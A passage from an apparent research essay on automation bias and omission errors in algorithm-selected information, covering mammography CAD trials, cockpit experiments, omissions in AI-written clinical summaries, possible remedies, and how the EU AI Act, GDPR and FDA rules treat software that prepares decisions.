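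| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% in AusDoc's headline is the difference between the two interval cancer rates. It could easily be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial does establish that the interval cancer rate under the AI arrangement wasn't more than 20% higher, the limit Gommers and colleagues had set in advance. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

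These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. So the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have come to light before the next round, and some might never have caused illness. The sensitivity figures therefore make the reduction in missed cancers look larger than it was.

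Even so, the result is reassuring, since most women in the AI group had their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work. But radiologists could still be missing more of the cancers with low scores than they would without the AI, as Alberdi and colleagues' readers did with unmarked ones. If so, the benefits elsewhere made up for those misses. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare how radiologists judge the same low-scoring cancers with and without the AI's output.

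### Missing advice and wrong advice

Wrong recommendations can do considerable harm, as the experiments with pilots and battlefield maps showed. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared wrong advice with missing advice. Participants ran a simulated process control system and diagnosed its faults. Some had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group a wrong diagnosis and the other group no diagnosis. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly made people slower.

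The comparison may make systems that omit information look less harmful than they are. When an aid that has always offered a diagnosis offers none, its user can see that she must make the diagnosis herself. But when a doctor gets a list of five selected facts, the list looks complete even if a sixth should have been on it.

Older experiments with simulated cockpits come closer to this situation. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes one in which 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on course while watching gauges and a map. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

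| Events | Average number handled correctly with the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time. Wrong advice again did more harm than missing advice, but this time missing advice did a lot of harm too.

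In Skitka's averages, a correct announcement raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, and a missing one lowered it by 38, so one omission cancelled the benefit of about three correct announcements. If omissions were the aid's only errors, it would do more good than harm as long as it missed less than about a quarter of events. If wrong instructions were its only errors, the limit would be about a sixth. Both limits hold only if people would rely just as much on a worse aid and all events are equally important. If the aid tends to miss the serious events, the limit for omissions is far lower.

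On average, the students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but they thought it had announced only 81%. They apparently knew that it missed some events and still relied on its announcements to decide when to look.

Professional pilots make similar errors. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had "glass cockpit" pilots, who fly with computer displays, go through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told so, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to "remember" signals they had expected but that never appeared. Asking a doctor whether her information was complete may therefore not reveal much.

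### What people infer from silence

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which people see only part of the evidence and know why they see that part. Suppose a program shows a doctor only a patient's blood pressure readings above 140. The patient has six readings: 120, 125, 125, 130, 150 and 160. The doctor sees the last two, which average 155, but all six average 135. If she remembers that there were four more readings, all 140 or lower, and guesses 125 for each, she gets the correct average.

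In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), Benjamin Enke gave people estimation problems in which some of the relevant numbers were hidden. A substantial share of them averaged only the numbers they could see. Further experiments suggested that many participants never thought of the hidden numbers, and that this happened more often when the problem was more complex. Real medical records are more complicated than laboratory problems, so people who see only part of a record may overlook what is missing even more often.

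Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied silence by someone with an interest in the outcome. One player sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or says nothing, but can't lie. The other player guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the first earns more when the guess is higher. In theory, staying silent shouldn't help the first player. A player with a 5 will reveal it, so silence means 4 or less. A player with a 4 then does better by revealing it too, and so on down, until silence can only mean a 1. In the experiment, players revealed high numbers and hid low ones, and many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least until they had repeated feedback.

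These players inferred too little from what they weren't shown, whereas the mammogram readers seem to have inferred too much from the absence of a mark. The difference may be that an unmarked film has an obvious meaning, that the software found nothing, while Enke's participants had to think of the missing numbers for themselves. In both cases people don't look for what was left out, either because they trust that nothing was missed or because the possibility doesn't occur to them.

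An omission matters most when the algorithm has processed the whole case before selecting what to show. If it has searched a patient's whole record and shows no allergy, the doctor will naturally conclude that the patient has none.

### Facts missing from AI-written summaries

Hospitals now use language models to summarise patients' records. These models select facts for the doctor, but they also rewrite them and can get them wrong.

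*OmitEHR* (2026) presents a program that looks for omissions in these summaries. Its developers ran it on 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians independently reviewed the ten most likely omissions from each. At least one clinician judged 141 of the 250 candidates to be clinically meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71. Of the 25 summaries, 24 had at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed.

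The clinicians agreed on only half of the omissions that either of them identified, so importance is partly a matter of opinion. The number of omissions found also depends on how thoroughly someone searches. When a general-purpose language model proposed the possible omissions instead, the clinicians agreed on an omission in only 12 of the same 25 summaries. A hospital that used that method alone might conclude that about half its summaries were complete.

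In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries in their own record system. Most of the comments were positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing information more often than invented information. In one serious case of invention, a summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate". Omissions probably make up a larger share of the errors than these comments suggest, because doctors have to know or check the record to notice that something is missing, while they can spot an odd statement just by reading the summary.

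Very incomplete summaries seem to be less common. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* covers a tool at a Dutch hospital, where 20 summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Of those 20, ten lacked the course of the illness, nine the management plan, five the diagnosis and five the medication. Some of this information is essential to whoever treats the patient next.

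Human authors also leave things out. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care*, clinicians rated both kinds of summary for 70 cases. They rated the AI's version higher in 25, partly because it didn't omit important information, and in one of these the human author had made a significant omission. An AI summary should therefore be compared with what the doctor would otherwise have read, which may be a colleague's hurried note.

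These figures describe the summaries, not what happened to patients. A missing fact does harm only if it would have changed a decision and the doctor doesn't find it elsewhere. She may have good reason not to look. Suppose one patient in ten has a serious drug allergy, and the summary leaves it out for one in twenty of those patients. When a summary mentions no allergy, the chance that the patient has one is about 0.55%. The doctor would have to check about 180 of these patients' full records, on average, to find one omission, and few doctors would keep that up. Yet among 10,000 patients, the summaries would leave out a serious allergy for 50.

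If the program improved and left out only one allergy in a hundred, ten patients would have an allergy missing, but the doctor would have to check about 900 records to find one of them. As a system improves, it leaves out less, but people are also less likely to catch each omission.

### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to warn people, and Skitka tested several kinds of warning in a second experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Some learned that they must verify every instruction, and others also learned about the two kinds of error that automation causes. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with each instruction. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and neither the training, the reminder nor working in pairs significantly changed that number. People trained about the errors did follow fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out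 of six instead of 3.84.

The same training worked for one kind of error and not the other, probably because an instruction from the aid gives people something to check at a particular moment. When the aid gives no instruction, nothing on the screen reminds them to check, so they have to monitor everything constantly, which is the work the aid was supposed to save them.

Stronger warnings may work better. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told people about the benefits or drawbacks of CAD before they searched mammograms. This had no effect in the first experiment. In the second, a more forceful warning with further instructions reduced over-reliance on CAD, and the result was similar when cancers were rarer.

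Another option is to let people ask for help when they want it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports an experiment in which some participants saw CAD marks automatically, while others could choose whether to use them.

| | Marks on request | Automatic marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 32% | 26% |
| False alarms | 17% | 30% |

Letting people choose when to see the marks almost halved the false alarms but made them miss more cancers. At these rates, if ten women in 1,000 had cancer, showing marks only on request would cause 0.6 more missed cancers and about 129 fewer false alarms. That might be a good tradeoff, but it doesn't solve the problem of omissions, because people in both groups missed many of the unmarked cancers.

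Requests had a better effect in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026). Participants compared two options by uncovering facts one at a time. Some could use a chatbot to make notes and ask for a summary of them, after which it asked what they still needed to know. In two experiments with 54 people each, those with the chatbot decided more accurately than those without it, especially when it was hard to predict where the useful facts would be. The chatbot summarised only what participants had written down, so it couldn't hide a fact that they had considered important. But participants did all the searching themselves, so the experiments don't show whether people would discover what an algorithm had left out.

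A request only helps if the person suspects that something is missing. *OmitEHR* avoids this problem by listing possible omissions. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten omissions it proposed for each summary. That is a useful rate, but someone has to read the list, and it won't include anything that both the summarizing program and *OmitEHR* miss.

Developers can also give the system more kinds of input. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tests a program that records patients' medication histories from video as well as sound, so that it can read the labels on packets. It made 46 errors in 2,160 items, and ten of these were omissions. The other 36 were wrong entries, including one that listed no known allergies for a patient with a prawn allergy. A doctor reading that entry would be worse off than if the field had been blank.

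In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens recommends transparency, which includes explaining how a system can fail, showing its level of confidence and giving people easy access to the raw data. Transparency reduced the harm from automation failures in 12 of 15 studies he and his colleagues reviewed, and increased it in none. Access to the raw data seems the most relevant part for omissions, but the readers of unmarked mammograms could see the raw data and still missed cancers.

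Wickens also recommends automating less, although that gives up some of the benefits. His third recommendation is to let people experience a failure during training, because they learn more reliably from experience than from a description. That might explain why Skitka's verbal instructions didn't reduce omissions. A hospital could train new users by giving them some summaries with an important fact removed, letting them decide, and then showing them the full record.

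## How does the law treat systems that prepare decisions and systems that make them?

Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have generally assumed that software is less dangerous when a person makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems that only prepare an assessment. EU data protection law restricts decisions made without human involvement, and American law exempts some software whose recommendations a doctor can check. All three rules are hard to apply to algorithms that only select information, because their errors can change a decision even though they never propose an answer.

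### Preparatory tasks under the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that normally count as high-risk, such as assessing job applicants or claims for public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't pose a significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A developer can claim this exemption if the system is only meant to do one of these things:

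- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files

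The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work.

Developers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. They must document their reasoning before a system goes on the market and register it in an EU database. If the authorities find that a developer misclassified a system to avoid the rules, they can fine the developer.

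The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, keeps both duties but shortens the database entry. Developers no longer have to include a summary of their reasons, so the public can see which ground a developer relies on but not why it applies. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

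### Does the exemption end where errors begin to matter?

The most detailed interpretation of Article 6(3) is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the lawyers Salgado Areias and de Sousa Costa, and the target for a final version is the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

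The draft interprets the exemption narrowly. In one of its examples, software that processes visa applications can be exempt if it files documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates, but not if it hides documents or labels them "useful" and "less useful".

This fits the theory of Noti and colleagues. A selecting algorithm can help or harm a doctor only by changing what she predicts, so one that had no material influence on her decisions would do neither.

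The distinction is less convincing for preparatory tasks. Under the draft, a system can be exempt if it gives an official general information, but not if it evaluates the case or recommends an answer. The European Commission gives the example of software that shows an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim. It considers this preparatory because the software doesn't analyse the individual case.

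Suppose the software leaves out the one provision that entitles the applicant to money. An official who doesn't know the rule may refuse the claim, and the omission would then have changed the outcome. Search raises the same problem. If a program returns ten pages from a 400-page file, the official may never read the other 390.

Guo and Spiess's hiring program, which shows a manager a few details from each application, would probably not be exempt. It chooses those details based on how they would affect the manager's estimate of that applicant. This looks like an evaluation of the case and may also be profiling.

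Under the draft, developers also can't avoid high-risk status just by requiring a human to be involved. They can't avoid it by dividing a system into exempt parts either, if the parts together materially influence decisions about individuals.

### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

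The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that the word "solely" does not exclude a system merely because its output goes to a human. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, provides lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained only the general method, claimed trade secrecy for the rest, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

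The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

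This test tracks how a score's errors reach decisions better than asking whether a human signed them, because a bank that nearly always follows the score will usually follow most of its errors too. But the test measures how much the bank relies on the score, not how many errors it catches. Suppose the score is wrong for 10% of applicants, and two banks each follow it 90% of the time. The first bank overrules it at random, so it corrects the score in 1% of all cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in 9%. With the 9% of cases where it follows a wrong score, it is wrong in 18%. The second bank overrules the score only when it is wrong, and makes no mistakes. Both banks draw equally strongly on the score. Still, a court can find out how often a bank follows a score much more easily than how often it is right to do so.

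Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to software that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. Advisers at the public employment service formally made the decisions, but the court sent the case back for a closer look at how far the estimates determined their decisions.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), about a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. Providing a complicated formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims trade secrecy, an authority or court must weigh that claim against the person's rights.

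It is unclear how these rulings would apply to a selecting algorithm, which gives no score to follow. A doctor may draw strongly on the test results she sees, but those results are facts about the patient. If an algorithm has access to the results before it selects which to show, it can sometimes move her across a decision threshold without giving her any conclusion. The reasoning in SCHUFA might extend to such a case, but the Court hasn't ruled on one.

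### Recommendations that a doctor can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from that category. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
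- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

The FDA interpreted these conditions strictly in its 2022 guidance. Software generally counted as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026, and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still generally counts as a device, because the professional may not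 have time to review the basis for its output.

Whether a system gives one recommendation or several was never a reliable guide to harm, since wrong rankings also misled people in the battlefield experiment. A better question is whether a doctor can check the system's reasoning, although she may not check it even when she can.

This condition works less well for omissions. The statute requires that the professional be able to review the software's recommendations, but a test the software leaves out may not appear in any of them. The FDA's 2022 guidance advises developers to tell users about missing or unexpected input data, but a program can have complete data and still choose the wrong tests.

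Even fully disclosing the omissions can have mixed results, as the three-test example shows. Suppose the software lists the tests it left out and lets the doctor add them. If it wrongly left out test 2 and showed her only test 3, she can add test 2, which cuts her error from 0.1325 to 0.0925. But if it correctly left out test 1, she will probably add that too. She gives test 1 a weight of 0.8 and believes this is right, so she expects it to reduce her error by 0.64, more than any other test, but adding it raises her error from 0.0925 to 0.2525. To prevent this, the software would have to convince her that it left out the test because she overrates it.

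### Software that chooses a doctor's tests

Suppose a hospital buys a program that selects three tests for each patient based on their symptoms and medical history. A doctor makes the diagnosis in either case, but in one version she approves the tests before they are done, and in the other the program orders them directly from the laboratory.

| | Doctor approves the tests | Program orders the tests |
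|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably high-risk | Probably high-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably doesn't apply, unless doctors approve almost every list | May apply if missing a test could seriously affect the patient |
| US device rules | May be exempt if the doctor can review the basis for the list | Probably a medical device |

The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks probably wouldn't keep this program from being classified as high-risk. The European Commission explains that the exemption covers only the uses listed in Annex III. The Act also classifies AI as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. EU medical device law generally requires such an assessment for software that provides information doctors use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. That wording covers both software that informs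 a doctor and software that gives her an answer.

If the program were a component of a larger medical product, its omissions could also make it relevant to safety, because the European Commission includes false negatives among the failures that can have this effect.

These rules may become lighter. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a proposal to move medical devices to the part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties don't apply directly. The Omnibus made that change only for machinery. But it requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 which duties can be limited for other products, including medical devices, where existing law gives equivalent protection.

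Under the GDPR, an algorithm's choice of tests could itself be an automated decision, even though a human makes the diagnosis. A patient who doesn't get a cancer scan may be affected as seriously as someone who is refused a loan. Article 22 is also stricter about automated decisions based on health data, which generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

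In the United States, the version that needs a professional's approval could avoid device regulation if it used only ordinary information from the patient's record. It would lose the exemption if it also analysed X-rays or heart traces. The version that orders tests directly would probably not qualify, because it acts without giving a professional a recommendation to review.

In the model of Noti and colleagues, the two versions cause the same errors if the doctor approves every list. Her review reduces the harm only if she notices that useful tests are missing, and it increases the harm if she adds tests that she misreads.

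### Should selecting algorithms get lighter rules?

The best argument for lighter rules is that a selecting algorithm influences the diagnosis less directly, which limits the damage from a bad model. If developers faced the same compliance costs for selecting and deciding algorithms, they would have less reason to choose selection. High costs could also keep useful software out of small hospitals.

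But that limit applies only to the average over patients, so it doesn't protect the few who have a rare disease if the program never orders the test for it.

Patients would also find it hard to complain about a test they never knew was missing. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, but not if the system is exempt. The exemption can therefore remove this right where the error is hardest to see. Requiring a record of which options a system considered and left out would help and would cost much less than the full set of high-risk duties.

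Human sign-off is a weak reason for lighter rules, because people often follow automated advice when it is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this problem by requiring developers of high-risk systems to help users stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, and it specifically mentions systems that provide information for human decisions.
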